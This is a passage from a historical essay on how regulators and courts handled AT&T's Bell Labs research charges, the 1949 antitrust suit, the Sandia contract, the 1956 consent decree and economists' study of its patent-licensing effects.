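The comparison failed in court. About 98% of Ebasco's work was for individual clients, but more than 90% of AT&T's work under the license contract served the operating companies as a group. Keith McHugh, an AT&T vice president, gave the example of a call from Portland, Oregon, to Portland, Maine, which used the equipment of Pacific, Long Lines and New England Telephone as a single machine. Electricity companies at opposite ends of the country did not need to coordinate their equipment like this.

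The commissioner's own lawyers wrote that he had never questioned the value of AT&T's services. His chief accountant testified that the method of payment mattered more to him than the amount. Oregon's Supreme Court reversed the orders in June 1950. In Lusk's view, the commissioner could reject spending because it was unreasonable, but not because he disliked how Pacific had contracted for it.

Regulators in Washington State had gone further and disallowed the whole fee because they could not trace a definite connection between the research and telephone service there. The state's Supreme Court overruled them in 1943. It thought that it would be impossible for each operating company to have its own laboratory, and that regulators should not refuse a fair share of the cost just because the benefits were hard to divide precisely.

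The Kansas dispute was about the meaning of "actual cost". A state law barred the state's utility commission from counting a charge by an affiliated company unless the utility showed, item by item, what the service had actually cost that affiliate. The commission decided that AT&T's apportioned costs did not qualify. In June 1950 the Kansas Supreme Court set aside the commission's order and approved a lower court's finding that the costs "did not cease to be actual when they were apportioned".

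These courts were right to accept shared costs, since requiring research to be done specifically for Kansas would have excluded nearly everything at Bell Labs. But costs can be divided accurately and still be charged to the wrong people. For example, a project might have cost exactly what AT&T claimed but mainly helped Western Electric sell switchboards. Regulators gave that possibility much more attention in the 1970s.

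### From a percentage to allocated cost

On 1 October 1974 AT&T gave up the percentage fee. It now studied its costs each year, added a return on the capital it used, subtracted patent royalties and divided the total among the operating companies and Long Lines. California's commission had demanded allocated costs 26 years earlier. The change did not bring lower charges, as the payments by Pacific and by the Chesapeake and Potomac Telephone Company of Maryland show:

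| Year | Pacific, $ million | Maryland company, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| 1974 | 29.6 | 5.8 |
| 1975 | 46.7 | 8.9 |
| 1976 | 59.3 | 11.2 |
| 1977 | 69.4 | 12.8 |

Pacific's payment rose by $22 million between 1973 and 1975, but research accounted for only $5 million of that. Pacific's allocated share of Bell Labs' research and fundamental development rose from $14.2 million to $19.2 million. The rest of the increase came from AT&T's other departments, including a rapidly growing marketing department, and from its return on capital. AT&T may have been absorbing some of these costs while the fee stood at 1%. If so, the new method moved existing costs to customers, and the figures exaggerate the growth in AT&T's spending.

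Kentucky and Massachusetts continued to allow only 1%. Their commissions found that neither AT&T nor the operating companies had shown greater benefits to justify the higher cost.

In Maryland, Buckalew and colleagues, who were consultants, found that the company's filing contained "no cost support" for the license contract expenses. This was neither a ruling nor a finding that the money was wasted. A company witness had asserted that the services were worth far more than their price, but the consultants replied that he had not supported this. They also said the company had not explained how it divided the fee among classes of customer. They wanted AT&T to list each cost and show how it helped people in Maryland, and did not recommend a flat limit of 1%.

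They also suggested questions for the commission to ask the company. If all telephone customers paid for basic research because it improved telephony in general, why did the results belong only to the Bell System? And why should today's customers pay for research that would mostly help later customers? The second question applies to almost any long-term research. A public authority may reasonably decide to pay for it anyway, but AT&T had put the charge into telephone bills without anyone making that decision openly.

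### California examines the laboratory's projects

California's commission made its first full investigation of the license contract in the late 1970s. Two staff accountants spent two years on it. One of them, Lloyd Humphrey, reviewed 85 Bell Labs projects that AT&T had charged to the contract. Western Electric paid for about 200 others.

By then other manufacturers were competing with Western Electric to supply telephones and office switchboards. They had to recover their research costs from their own sales, while Western Electric could use research that telephone customers had already paid for. Humphrey argued that research leading to a product was part of that product's cost. Bell Labs spent $218.0 million on research and fundamental development in the year to April 1976. Humphrey classified $153.9 million of this as product-related and would have charged it to Western Electric.

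His definition was too broad. He counted better ways of using existing equipment as product development, reasoning that no improvement is possible without a new product. The commission found no basis for this assumption. Pacific had shown that some of the work he wanted to exclude was practical, such as finding ways to get water out of underground cables and setting wiring standards for mobile homes.

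McKay defended the research by describing how it happened. The first transistor, he said, was part of a laboratory experiment and had no commercial use at that stage. He also said that the tiny lasers that send signals through optical fibres had been failing after an average of 10,000 hours, a little over a year. Researchers discovered that a small defect grew into a line that destroyed the laser, and others designed a structure that resisted it. The average life rose to a million hours.

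The laser work illustrates the commission's problem. More reliable lasers would give customers a better network and Western Electric a better product to sell, and no accounting rule can neatly separate the two benefits.

Other projects were much easier to judge. "Engineering Studies of Business Communications Systems" largely concerned the features and prices of Western Electric's office switchboards, mainly the Dimension model. AT&T had authorised nearly $7 million for the project over 1975 and 1976 and charged all of it to the license contract. In effect, households were helping to pay for a product that Western Electric sold to businesses in competition with other firms.

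The commission judged expenses by whether they were of "direct and primary benefit" to telephone customers. In June 1979, it applied that test and disallowed half the cost of basic research, applied research and systems engineering (the work of planning the network). It allowed the full cost of quality assurance, partly because Bell Labs' inspectors could stop Western Electric from shipping faulty equipment. It rejected the staff's proposed change to the treatment of patent costs because the change would apparently have cost customers more.

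The commission chose one half as a compromise. It thought basic and applied research were equally useful to the network and to future products, but it had no way to calculate the proportions. For systems engineering, it also treated Pacific's refusal to produce the files on several projects as a failure of proof. This was fair, because Pacific was asking customers to pay for work that it would not let the other parties examine.

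Together, the commission's adjustments, including those to AT&T's own departments, reduced the license contract expense in Pacific's rates from $40.2 million to $32.6 million. The commission ordered Pacific to propose refunds and lower rates. But because the 1950 judgment still applied, the commission could not stop Pacific from paying AT&T the full amount.

### Did regulators doubt the research?

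California's commission wrote in 1979 that Pacific belonged to a high-technology industry and should be able to support research that ultimately helped its customers. In these disputes, regulators doubted AT&T's figures and, increasingly, that telephone customers benefited most from Bell Labs' work, but none of the disputes was about the quality of its science.

That second doubt does affect the research argument, because AT&T told the public that its research benefited everyone, while a commission had to ask whether it benefited the people paying telephone bills. A solar cell could be a great invention without justifying a higher price for local calls. If a commission refused to charge telephone customers for such work, that implied only that someone else should pay for it, whether Western Electric's buyers, AT&T's shareholders or taxpayers.

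Morris Tanenbaum, a vice president of AT&T, testified that if the operating companies stopped paying for Bell Labs' research, much of it would probably not be done. He said Western Electric could not be expected to take it over, because it went far beyond what manufacturers normally support, and no single operating company could afford it. His claim is plausible for basic physics but less so for the design of office switchboards, which competing manufacturers had to finance themselves.

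The disallowances could not show whether he was right. When a commission refused to let an operating company charge customers for research, the company still paid AT&T, and the company's shareholders, mainly AT&T itself, bore the loss. AT&T could therefore keep Bell Labs the same size for as long as it was willing to accept a lower profit.

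## How did Bell Labs help AT&T keep Western Electric in the 1949 antitrust case?

State commissions could reduce what AT&T earned on its research, but they could not change who owned Bell Labs or Western Electric. The Justice Department tried to do that in a suit filed in federal court in New Jersey on 14 January 1949. It settled seven years later, and AT&T kept both companies. Bell Labs helped by doing military work, which won AT&T an ally in the Defense Department, and by producing patents that AT&T could offer instead of giving up Western Electric.

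### What the government asked for

The government charged AT&T and Western Electric with monopolising the manufacture, distribution, sale and installation of telephone equipment. According to Watzinger and colleagues, the government alleged, among other things, that AT&T had threatened telephone companies with patent suits to make them take its licences, and had kept the basic vacuum-tube patents from the telegraph industry. It also alleged that AT&T had refused to buy equipment it knew to be superior because it did not control the patents.

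The complaint was largely the work of Holmes Baldridge, who had been chief counsel of the federal telephone investigation in the 1930s and now ran a section of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title confuses Western Electric with the telegraph company) describes his long frustration that nobody had acted on the investigation's conclusions. He later told Congress that the suit had been mostly his personal project. The government wanted the court to order four main changes:

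- AT&T would give up Western Electric, which would become three competing manufacturers.
- Western Electric would sell its half of Bell Labs to AT&T.
- The Bell companies would buy equipment by competitive bidding, without exclusive contracts.
- AT&T would license its patents to everyone at reasonable royalties.

Competitive bidding was the reform that Commissioner Walker had proposed in 1938.

Under this plan Bell Labs would have stayed intact, with AT&T as its only owner, but it would have lost its connection to the factory. Western Electric paid Bell Labs for design work, but three independent manufacturers might have preferred to hire their own designers. AT&T could have paid for the designs itself and let manufacturers bid to build them, but engineers and factory managers would have worked for different companies. Basic research was in less danger, since AT&T already paid for it.

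AT&T filed its answer in April 1949. It denied the charges and argued that an earlier antitrust suit over radio patents, which ended in 1932, had already settled the matter, according to a later ruling in the same case, *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Biunno, 1981). AT&T also had some good evidence on prices, since California's utility commission had just found that Western Electric charged 45% less than the average independent manufacturer. This suggests that the Bell companies weren't overpaying by the standards of the day. But Western Electric made equipment in far larger quantities than anyone else and had guaranteed customers, so its costs should have been lower, and nobody could say what three competing companies would have charged in its place.

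### The Sandia contract

Four months after the Justice Department sued, another part of the government asked AT&T for help with nuclear weapons. Sandia Laboratory, outside Albuquerque, New Mexico, had begun in 1945 as a division of Los Alamos that assembled parts for the first atomic bombs. Officials who inspected the country's weapons laboratories in 1946 and 1947 found that the country did not have the large stockpile of bombs they had assumed. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, thought that somebody had to redesign the bomb as a practical field weapon and that a laboratory could not do this alone. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history that Sandia published, quotes him on the need for "factory management".

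The University of California ran Los Alamos and wanted to give up Sandia, because its regents thought a university should not be involved with weapons production in peacetime. The commission considered several companies. Mervin Kelly, then executive vice president of Bell Labs, had studied Sandia at the government's request and supported bringing in industrial managers. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Labs, sat on the commission's General Advisory Committee, which was "much more impressed" with the Bell System than with the other candidates, according to Sandia Lab News (1974). The request can't have been a complete surprise to AT&T, but this doesn't show that AT&T sought the contract, since Kelly and Buckley were obvious people to consult about running a large technical laboratory.

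On 10 May 1949 Lilienthal and the military recommended AT&T. Lilienthal asked President Truman to show a personal interest and gave him several drafts of a letter. On 13 May Truman sent one of them to Leroy Wilson, AT&T's president, and a similar note to Buckley. In the letter to Wilson, Truman called the work extremely important and urgent, and offered AT&T "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest" (The White House, 1949).

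Lilienthal and two colleagues visited Wilson at his home on 30 May. Wilson was worried about the antitrust suit, the amount of defence work AT&T was already doing, and the fee, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab*. He insisted on taking no fee or profit, because accusations of war profiteering had badly hurt DuPont. He asked how the government could want AT&T for this job while the Justice Department was trying to break up the combination that made it suitable, and he wanted an assurance that nobody would use the contract against AT&T in court. General James McCormack, one of the visitors, reported the next day that AT&T would take the job if the commission could establish where it stood on the antitrust case.

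On 6 June the commission's lawyers met Peyton Ford, the assistant to the Attorney General, and Herbert Bergson, the head of the Antitrust Division. Ford and Bergson agreed that there was "no reason, from an antitrust standpoint," to hold up the contract, but they promised nothing about the suit.

When McCormack saw him a week later, Wilson further asked that the record show that the government had approached AT&T, and he requested a statement explaining the decision to stockholders. McCormack reported that Wilson feared an accusation that AT&T had devised the contract as "a wedge" in the antitrust case, and that he was anxious for the case to "stand on its overall merits". Wilson also wanted Truman to know about these concerns, so that the President would be prepared if a reporter asked.

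Lilienthal spoke to Truman and reported back to Wilson, who wrote a note for his own files. According to Lilienthal, Truman understood Wilson's concern but thought that neither AT&T nor the commission needed to worry. Wilson wrote that Lilienthal also seemed to imply that "there is no program by the Department of Justice to press the Western suit". Wilson felt that the Bell System could carry on as it was "without further attack", but he added that Lilienthal had only hinted at these things.

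Wilson accepted the contract on 1 July. In his letter he pointed out that the Justice Department was trying to end "the very same" relationship between Western Electric, Bell Labs and the rest of the System that gave AT&T its "unique qualifications". He promised that Western Electric and Bell Labs would "work as one" at Sandia, as they did in the telephone business. This repeated the integration claim, which was now much harder for the government to dismiss because the Atomic Energy Commission had chosen AT&T for its integration. On 1 November, while the government was asking a court to split AT&T in three, a new subsidiary of Western Electric took over Sandia's nuclear weapons engineering and its 1,720 employees.

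### Did AT&T want leverage?

Some critics have suggested that AT&T took on Sandia mainly to improve its position in the antitrust case. McCormack's report gives them some support, since it shows that AT&T made an antitrust assurance a condition of taking the job. Wilson also made sure that his argument about the suit reached the President and appeared in the formal acceptance, where AT&T could cite it later.

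Furman was more sympathetic. She emphasised AT&T's long record of public service and thought Wilson had a valid point about the suit. She also observed that AT&T had little to gain from a contract without profit except the government's goodwill. But that goodwill was valuable to AT&T while the government was suing it. Furman was also writing for a laboratory that AT&T still managed.

Wilson seems more cautious than scheming in these documents. He probably wouldn't have drawn so much attention to the possibility of a secret bargain if he had wanted one. But he could have welcomed the advantage even while he feared being accused of making a bargain. His private note shows that he listened closely for any sign that the suit would come to nothing. The note is weak evidence of a promise, because it records his impression of Lilienthal's hints about what other officials intended.

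For about two years, events were consistent with the hints. The court record contains nothing between AT&T's answer in April 1949 and the autumn of 1951, when the government demanded company documents. But Truman's Justice Department was short of money and staff for its antitrust programme, which could explain the delay without any understanding over Sandia. If anyone had promised to leave the case alone, the demand for documents shows that the promise did not last.

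### The request to suspend the case

By 1952 the United States was fighting in Korea, and AT&T asked the government to postpone the case until the war ended. On 28 February 1952 Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, asked Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, to help persuade the Justice Department. The same day, AT&T's lawyers told the Attorney General, J. Howard McGrath, that key executives at Bell Labs and Western Electric were having to neglect defence projects to prepare for the trial. Greene (1983) gives this account, based on a 1959 House report, in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, his review of the later settlement that broke up AT&T.

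This argument was about busy people's time, so even if it was correct, it justified only a delay and had no bearing on who should own Western Electric. Lovett asked McGrath for an indefinite postponement on 20 March. The House investigators later found that nobody in the Defense Department had independently checked whether a trial would impede the war effort, or whether the lawyers would need the people doing defence work.

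Watzinger and colleagues wrote that AT&T obtained a freeze of the case, while Greene wrote that the Attorney General refused one. Both relied on the House report. AT&T probably got no formal suspension but enjoyed most of the benefits of one. After the court ordered AT&T to hand over documents in late 1951, the record is blank until 27 April 1953, when the company received two more months to finish.

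### The approach to the Eisenhower administration

President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with a more conservative view of antitrust law. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Antitrust Division, inherited 144 active cases and wanted to resolve as many as he could quickly. According to Time, he finished 148 old cases in his first two and a half years but also filed 118 new ones.

AT&T's executives and lawyers met officials of the Justice and Defense Departments throughout the first half of 1953. According to History of Computer Communications, Justice Department officials suggested in private meetings that spring and summer that they might let AT&T keep Western Electric in return for a face-saving concession. They had a consent decree in mind, which also suited AT&T. Private firms suing the company for damages could use a judgment against it at trial as evidence that it had broken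 the law, but they could not use a consent decree entered before the court heard any testimony.

The most notorious conversation took place on 27 June 1953, when T. Brooke Price, AT&T's general counsel, spoke with Herbert Brownell, the new Attorney General, at a conference of lawyers and judges in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia. By Price's account, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and thought AT&T could easily find practices that it might agree to give up "with no real injury" to its business.

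Price did not write this down until March 1954, and his account is one side's memory of a private talk. But he had no obvious reason to invent it, and Shanahan (1974) recalled in the New York Times that he later described Brownell's suggestion as "a little friendly tip". If Price remembered correctly, Brownell, who was in charge of the government's case, invited the defendant to choose its own penalties and told it to choose ones that would not harm it.

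AT&T went back to the Defense Department because Brownell had not clearly said it could keep Western Electric. That summer the department asked AT&T for a memorandum explaining why the military should care about ending the case. In early July AT&T delivered one that its staff had worded as if the Defense Department had written it. The following week Charles E. Wilson, Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense (not the Wilson who ran AT&T in 1949), signed a letter identical to the memorandum apart from two fairly minor changes. The department had it hand-delivered to Brownell.

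In the letter, the Secretary of Defense used AT&T's own words to warn the Attorney General that separating Western Electric would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" on which critical defence projects depended. He wrote that this would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". AT&T had asked only for time in 1952, but the Secretary was now arguing that national security required the company's existing structure.

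The warning could have been true even though AT&T drafted it, and officials often have to ask a contractor for the facts about its own work. The Defense Department did depend on the Bell System. During the Second World War, Bell Labs worked on around a thousand military projects, including radar, tank radios and machines for scrambling secret messages. By 1953 AT&T was also building missiles and running Sandia, and it would soon get a large contract for SAGE, a computer network for air defence.

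The letter is nearly worthless, though, as evidence of what the military had concluded for itself. The Defense Department did not investigate whether Bell Labs and an independent Western Electric could have continued the same projects under contract, and nobody else seems to have asked. They might have managed, since Western Electric's subsidiary at Sandia had to work with Los Alamos, which the University of California still ran. But Lilienthal had wanted an industrial company for Sandia because he thought research and production should be under one management.

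### The settlement talks

AT&T made its offer in May 1954 and put it in writing on 4 June. Its only major concession was to license all its patents at reasonable royalties, which the government had requested in 1949 along with the breakup. AT&T already licensed patents to many companies for between 1% and 6% of the net sales price, with lower rates for those that offered their own patents in exchange. The offer would have changed little for firms that already had licences, but it was worth more to any firm that AT&T had turned away.

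Investors may have sensed that the case would end well for AT&T. Watzinger and colleagues found that by early 1954 its share price had gained about 11% relative to what the wider market would have predicted, with a large jump in March. They connected the jump with Price's memorandum, which he wrote that month. But the memorandum was private and described a conversation from the previous June, so it could have moved the price only if somebody leaked it. The shares hardly reacted when the decree came out in 1956.

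In the autumn of 1955 the Justice Department asked the FCC whether AT&T needed to give up Western Electric. It told AT&T about the request, and AT&T immediately contacted each commissioner to give its view. Bernard Strassburg, a staff lawyer at the FCC, drafted the reply. He described the rate reductions the commission had negotiated and its power to examine telephone companies' costs. In two other paragraphs, he admitted that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them, and noted that the commission's power depended on its resources, implying that it had too few. The commissioners left both paragraphs out of the final reply and told the Justice Department that divestiture was not essential.

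These omissions mattered because the case for leaving AT&T intact depended on regulators being able to control it. The Justice Department was about to rely on the FCC to restrain Western Electric's prices, but the FCC's lawyer did not think the agency could determine whether those prices were reasonable.

In December 1955 the Justice Department told AT&T that it would consider a decree of the "general character" the company had suggested eighteen months earlier. The two sides agreed on the terms within weeks.

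### The decree of 24 January 1956

Judge Thomas Meaney approved the settlement after a hearing whose transcript runs to six pages. He was glad to be finished with what he called a "very, very vexatious problem". The government had received more than it originally wanted on patents and almost nothing on the structure of the company:

| What the government wanted in 1949 | What the decree required |
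|---|---|
| AT&T gives up Western Electric, which becomes three companies | AT&T keeps Western Electric whole |
| Western Electric sells its half of Bell Labs to AT&T | No change |
| Bell companies buy equipment by competitive bidding | No bidding, but Western Electric must keep accounts that show its costs |
| AT&T licenses its patents at reasonable royalties | Older patents free to most applicants, later ones at reasonable royalties |
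| | AT&T stays out of businesses other than regulated communications |

The decree, which Western Electric later reprinted in its managers' handbook, *Western Electric*, let anyone apply for a licence under any Bell System patent, with a minor exception for one subsidiary. Licences were free for patents issued before 24 January 1956 that AT&T had shared with General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse under a set of agreements from 1932. Those three companies had to pay reasonable royalties for these patents unless they gave AT&T free licences in return. Watzinger and colleagues count 7,820 patents freed by the decree, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Everybody had to pay for patents issued after the decree.

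In exchange, an applicant had to license to AT&T, at reasonable royalties, any of its own patents that were useful for public communications services. If the two sides could not agree on a price within 90 days, either could ask the court to set one, and each had to justify the terms it wanted. AT&T also had to supply American licensees with drawings and specifications of the equipment that Western Electric made for the Bell companies. It could charge for collecting and copying these and for a reasonable share of the development cost.

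The other main restriction limited AT&T to communications services whose charges were subject to public regulation, and Western Electric to the kinds of equipment that the Bell System used. The exceptions included telephone directories, experiments and work for the federal government, so AT&T could keep its military business. It could also go on making the artificial larynx, a device that lets people speak after losing their voice box. But Western Electric had to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that made sound equipment for films and had sales of $16 million in 1955.

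Barnes evidently expected regulation to protect telephone customers from a company that still made nearly all its own equipment. The Justice Department could ask the court to change the decree if a substantial number of states stopped regulating telephone charges. It could also ask at any time for an order requiring Western Electric to sell telephone equipment to independent companies on equal terms.

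The decree was tougher than AT&T's 1954 offer, which would have let the company charge for all its patents and set no major limit on which businesses it could enter. AT&T ended up giving thousands of its patents away. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported in *IBM, AT&T Agree to Release Patents; RCA Licensing Setup May Be Next* (1956) that Cleo Craig, by then AT&T's president, called the terms "severe" but was pleased that the relationships among manufacturing, research and telephone service would "remain intact". Brownell predicted that the judgment would help the electronics industry expand. The magazine also reported that IBM had settled its own antitrust case the same week by agreeing to license patents and to sell machines it had previously only rented out.

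According to Business Week at the time, the government had to give up splitting Western Electric to get the patents, while AT&T had to free its patents to keep its corporate structure. On this view, Bell Labs supplied the patents AT&T bargained with, as well as part of its argument for keeping Western Electric. AT&T had long used its patents to bargain with rival companies, and in 1956 it made a similar trade with the government.

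### The House investigation

Antitrust officials called the decree a "major victory", but Barnes described it to the press as a "major compromise". A House antitrust subcommittee under Emanuel Celler, a Brooklyn Democrat, began investigating the decree in 1957 and held hearings in 1958. The Justice Department refused to hand over its files or answer specific questions. The subcommittee called this obstruction "unparalleled" in its experience and had to work from the files of AT&T, Western Electric, the FCC and the Defense Department. The Defense Department cooperated, but it also gave AT&T the same documents, including correspondence between the Defense Secretary and the Attorney General, one day after the company asked for them.

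In a report published in January 1959, the subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit". It objected mainly that the monopoly in telephone equipment continued, because AT&T still controlled Western Electric and Western Electric was still the exclusive supplier to the Bell companies. It also accused Brownell of partiality towards AT&T that was "incompatible with the duties of his public office".

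Celler was especially angry about the court hearing. Judge Meaney's only substantive question had been whether AT&T would give patent licensees a general explanation of its know-how as well as drawings and specifications. The government's lawyer said it would. AT&T did not think the decree required such an explanation, but its lawyer kept quiet. Celler thought this silence was "very much akin to deception on the court".

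Celler, a Democrat, had reason to make the settlement look as bad as possible for Eisenhower's Republican administration. But the most damaging evidence in his report came from AT&T's own memoranda. The affair became one of the few big scandals of Eisenhower's presidency, although nobody was charged with a crime.

Barnes defended the decree. He thought confining AT&T to regulated communications would be enough to prevent excessive prices and stop the company from shutting out other suppliers. (Watzinger and colleagues mistakenly call Barnes the presiding judge, perhaps because the press called him "Judge Barnes".) AT&T's officials told the subcommittee that compulsory licensing would greatly reduce the company's dominance of the telephone business.

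Barnes had a reasonable case on one point. A company that could not sell computers or radios could not use its telephone profits to take over those markets, which was a real restriction on the owner of the transistor patents. But confining AT&T to the telephone business did not help rival telephone manufacturers. They could now use AT&T's patents but might still sell nothing to the operating companies, which AT&T owned. The prediction that AT&T would lose its dominance was wrong. When the Justice Department sued again in 1974, the Bell System had 82% of the telephone business and 90% of long-distance service, almost the same shares as in the 1950s. The department itself then said that the 1956 decree had been inadequate.

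### How much did the research matter?

The change of administration probably mattered most. AT&T was just as important to national defence in 1952 as in 1953, and the country was at war, yet Truman's Attorney General would not formally suspend the case. Five months after Eisenhower took office, his Attorney General wanted to get rid of it. IBM's settlement also suggests that the new officials were content to open up patents in such cases, since IBM obtained similar terms with no equivalent of Bell Labs or Sandia. The comparison is rough, because IBM was in a different industry and faced different charges. But it is also quite possible that Truman's Justice Department, which had barely touched the AT&T case for two years, would never have taken it to trial.

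Defense Secretary Charles Wilson's letter may well have helped to decide the terms of the settlement, but it cannot have caused Brownell's wish to settle, because Brownell had spoken to Price more than a week earlier. Dropping the demand for Western Electric meant giving up the main purpose of the suit, and Brownell could defend that more easily if the Secretary of Defense had told him that the alternative would endanger the country. Watzinger and colleagues at one point attribute the lack of a breakup to the Defense Department's lobbying, but elsewhere say that the reason is unclear. The second statement is safer, because the Justice Department never opened its files.

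The defence argument depended on Bell Labs' development work, not its basic science. The Defense Department wanted working radars, missiles and bombs, which came from Western Electric's factories and the large part of Bell Labs that did development. The letter to Brownell was about disrupting current projects rather than losing future discoveries. Research had a more direct effect through the patents, without which AT&T would have had much less to offer the government.

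The best evidence that AT&T was right about integration is that the Atomic Energy Commission chose it for Sandia. The commission had no stake in the antitrust suit and believed a company with both a great laboratory and a great manufacturer would do the job better than its competitors. But AT&T did not need to own operating companies such as Pacific Telephone and New York Telephone to build weapons. The Justice Department could have proposed separating Western Electric and Bell Labs together from the operating companies, which would have opened the equipment market and kept the military team in one company. Baldridge instead wanted AT&T to keep Bell Labs and sell Western Electric. AT&T had a strong objection to this plan because it would have split the military team, and it never had to argue against the alternative.

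## Did the 1956 decree show that innovation needed the monopoly?

The 1956 decree left AT&T's monopoly in place but took away its control over thousands of patents. Economists can therefore use it to study the effect of giving other companies free access to Bell Labs' inventions. Their results suggest that the inventions did more good once AT&T could no longer decide who used them, except in the telephone business, where rivals still had almost nobody to sell to. The decree can't show whether a smaller or less protected AT&T would have made the inventions, because Bell Labs had made them before 1956.

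### Comparing Bell's patents with others

The main evidence comes from Watzinger and colleagues, who released a working paper on the decree in 2017 and published a revised version in 2020. They wanted to know how many inventions by other companies built on the 7,820 patents that the decree freed. Nobody keeps such a count, so they counted patent citations instead. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if those are free to use, so a citation to a Bell patent suggests that somebody has taken Bell's work further. The measure is imperfect because patent examiners add some citations themselves and many useful products never lead to a patent.

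The economists compared each Bell patent with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations by 1949, when the government sued. They needed this comparison because inventors cite patents less as they age, which would have made a simple count of citations before and after the decree misleading. They used only Bell patents published before the suit, because AT&T might have changed what it patented in response. They found matches for 4,533 of these 4,731 patents, with 70,180 patents in the comparison group.

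They then measured how citations by other companies changed in each group. The working paper's estimates imply these averages:

| Citations per patent per year | 1949–54 | 1955–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Citations fell in both groups as the patents aged, but they fell by 0.020 less for Bell's. If they had fallen as much for Bell's patents as for the others, Bell's would have received 0.115 citations a year, so the extra 0.020 is an increase of about 17%.

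The calculation assumes that citations to both groups would have changed by the same amount without the decree, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can test this directly, but citations to the two groups moved closely together from 1949 to 1954. In addition, 58% of the freed patents had their main use outside telecommunications. The decree covered those only because AT&T owned them, so officials are unlikely to have picked out patents that were about to become popular.

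The economists also checked four companies whose access did not change: General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which did not get the general free licence, and International Telephone and Telegraph, which already shared patents with Bell. None of the extra citations came from these companies, which suggests that there was no general surge of interest in Bell's technologies. But this evidence is limited because all four were large, established firms, and such firms hardly changed their behaviour even when they did gain free access.

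### Who used the freed patents?

If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree led to about 940 extra citations in six years. The working paper's margin of error implies a gain of anywhere from roughly 7% to 28%. Watzinger and colleagues valued the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion in today's money in the working paper and $5.8 billion in the published version. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that none of these inventions would have existed without the decree.

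The two versions also differ slightly on timing. In the working paper, citations to Bell's patents began to pull ahead in 1955, which the economists attributed to AT&T's 1954 offer to license its patents. In the published results, summarised in the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the gap opened in 1956. It closed around 1960 or 1961, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

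Newcomers accounted for 70% of the increase in follow-on invention, though they made only a third of all citations to Bell's patents. Watzinger and colleagues classed inventors and companies as young and small if they had filed their first patent less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Follow-on invention by this group rose by 32%, against about 6% for everyone else, and the 6% is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

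AT&T's earlier discount for companies with patents to trade probably explains the difference, since new companies rarely had patents. After 1956 they could license AT&T's older patents without bargaining or paying royalties.

Bell Labs also lost some important researchers in the 1950s, who might have taken their knowledge to new companies even without the decree. To check this, the economists separated out people who had once patented for Bell and their co-inventors. Citations from this group fell relative to the comparison patents, while citations from unrelated inventors rose. So former employees do not explain the gain. They probably had better access than outsiders before the decree.

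The economists also counted all new patents by other companies, whether or not they cited Bell. Applications rose by about 25% in narrow fields where Bell had at least one freed patent, compared with related fields where it had none. This is weaker evidence, because the rise began in 1953, well before the decree, and Bell may have tended to patent in fields that were about to grow anyway.

### Why did the telephone business gain so little?

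The government had sued over telephone equipment, and 42% of the freed patents had their main use there. Yet Watzinger and colleagues found that almost all the extra citations came from patents unrelated to telecommunications, many of them in fields such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. The total number of telecommunications patents grew somewhat faster in fields where Bell had freed patents, but this increase was about half as large as the one outside telecommunications. In the version published in 2020, they concluded that innovation increased only outside telecommunications.

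Their explanation is foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of a market by controlling its customers, supplies or patents. The decree opened the patents, but the operating companies kept buying from Western Electric. A witness told the House antitrust subcommittee that permission to make equipment was "rather a useless thing" without a market for it. Even Stanley Barnes, who negotiated the decree for the government, had said in May 1954 that licensing at reasonable rates was "only good window dressing", because Western Electric's exclusive position was already secure.

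AT&T could also stop subscribers from buying their own equipment. The telephone companies' tariffs (the terms of service they filed with the FCC) banned any attachment the company had not supplied, and a subscriber who broke the rule could lose service. The best-known dispute concerned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. Its manufacturer had sold more than 125,000 since 1921, but some distributors stopped selling it after the telephone companies warned them that customers could not use it.

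The manufacturer complained to the FCC in December 1948. The commission heard the case in 1950, initially ruled against the manufacturer in 1951, and then took more than four years after the final oral argument to reach essentially the same conclusion. It found that the cup did no physical harm to the telephone network but could make the speaker's voice quieter and less clear, and it thought this was enough to justify the ban.

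The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in November 1956, in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America*. AT&T and its allies accepted that subscribers could cup a hand around the mouthpiece and speak quietly, which muffled the voice in much the same way as the Hush-a-Phone. Judge Bazelon thought it unreasonable to forbid a device that did this while leaving the hand free. He wrote that subscribers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

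He also noticed that the procedure favoured AT&T, which could sell its own equipment until the commission stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the commission's permission. The Hush-A-Phone company waited almost eight years to win its case over a plastic cup. A firm that wanted to sell a better telephone would have expected a harder case, and free access to Bell's patents would not have helped it win.

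Foreclosure is a convincing explanation, but the patent data cannot prove it. Watzinger and colleagues inferred it by assuming that licensing would otherwise have had similar effects in every industry. But telephone equipment might have differed for other reasons. For example, some of its manufacturers may already have had licences from AT&T, so they would have gained less from the decree. The economists did rule out a shortage of new ideas in telephone technology, because Bell's own patenting in the field showed no sign of slowing.

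### The transistor licences

AT&T had begun to license its most valuable patents to other companies before the decree. In April 1952, more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how to make transistors, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory. Over 30 companies then bought a licence, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties (about $245,000 in today's money). The royalty was 5% of the transistor's selling price at first and 2% from 1953. AT&T charged no royalty on transistors used in hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell.

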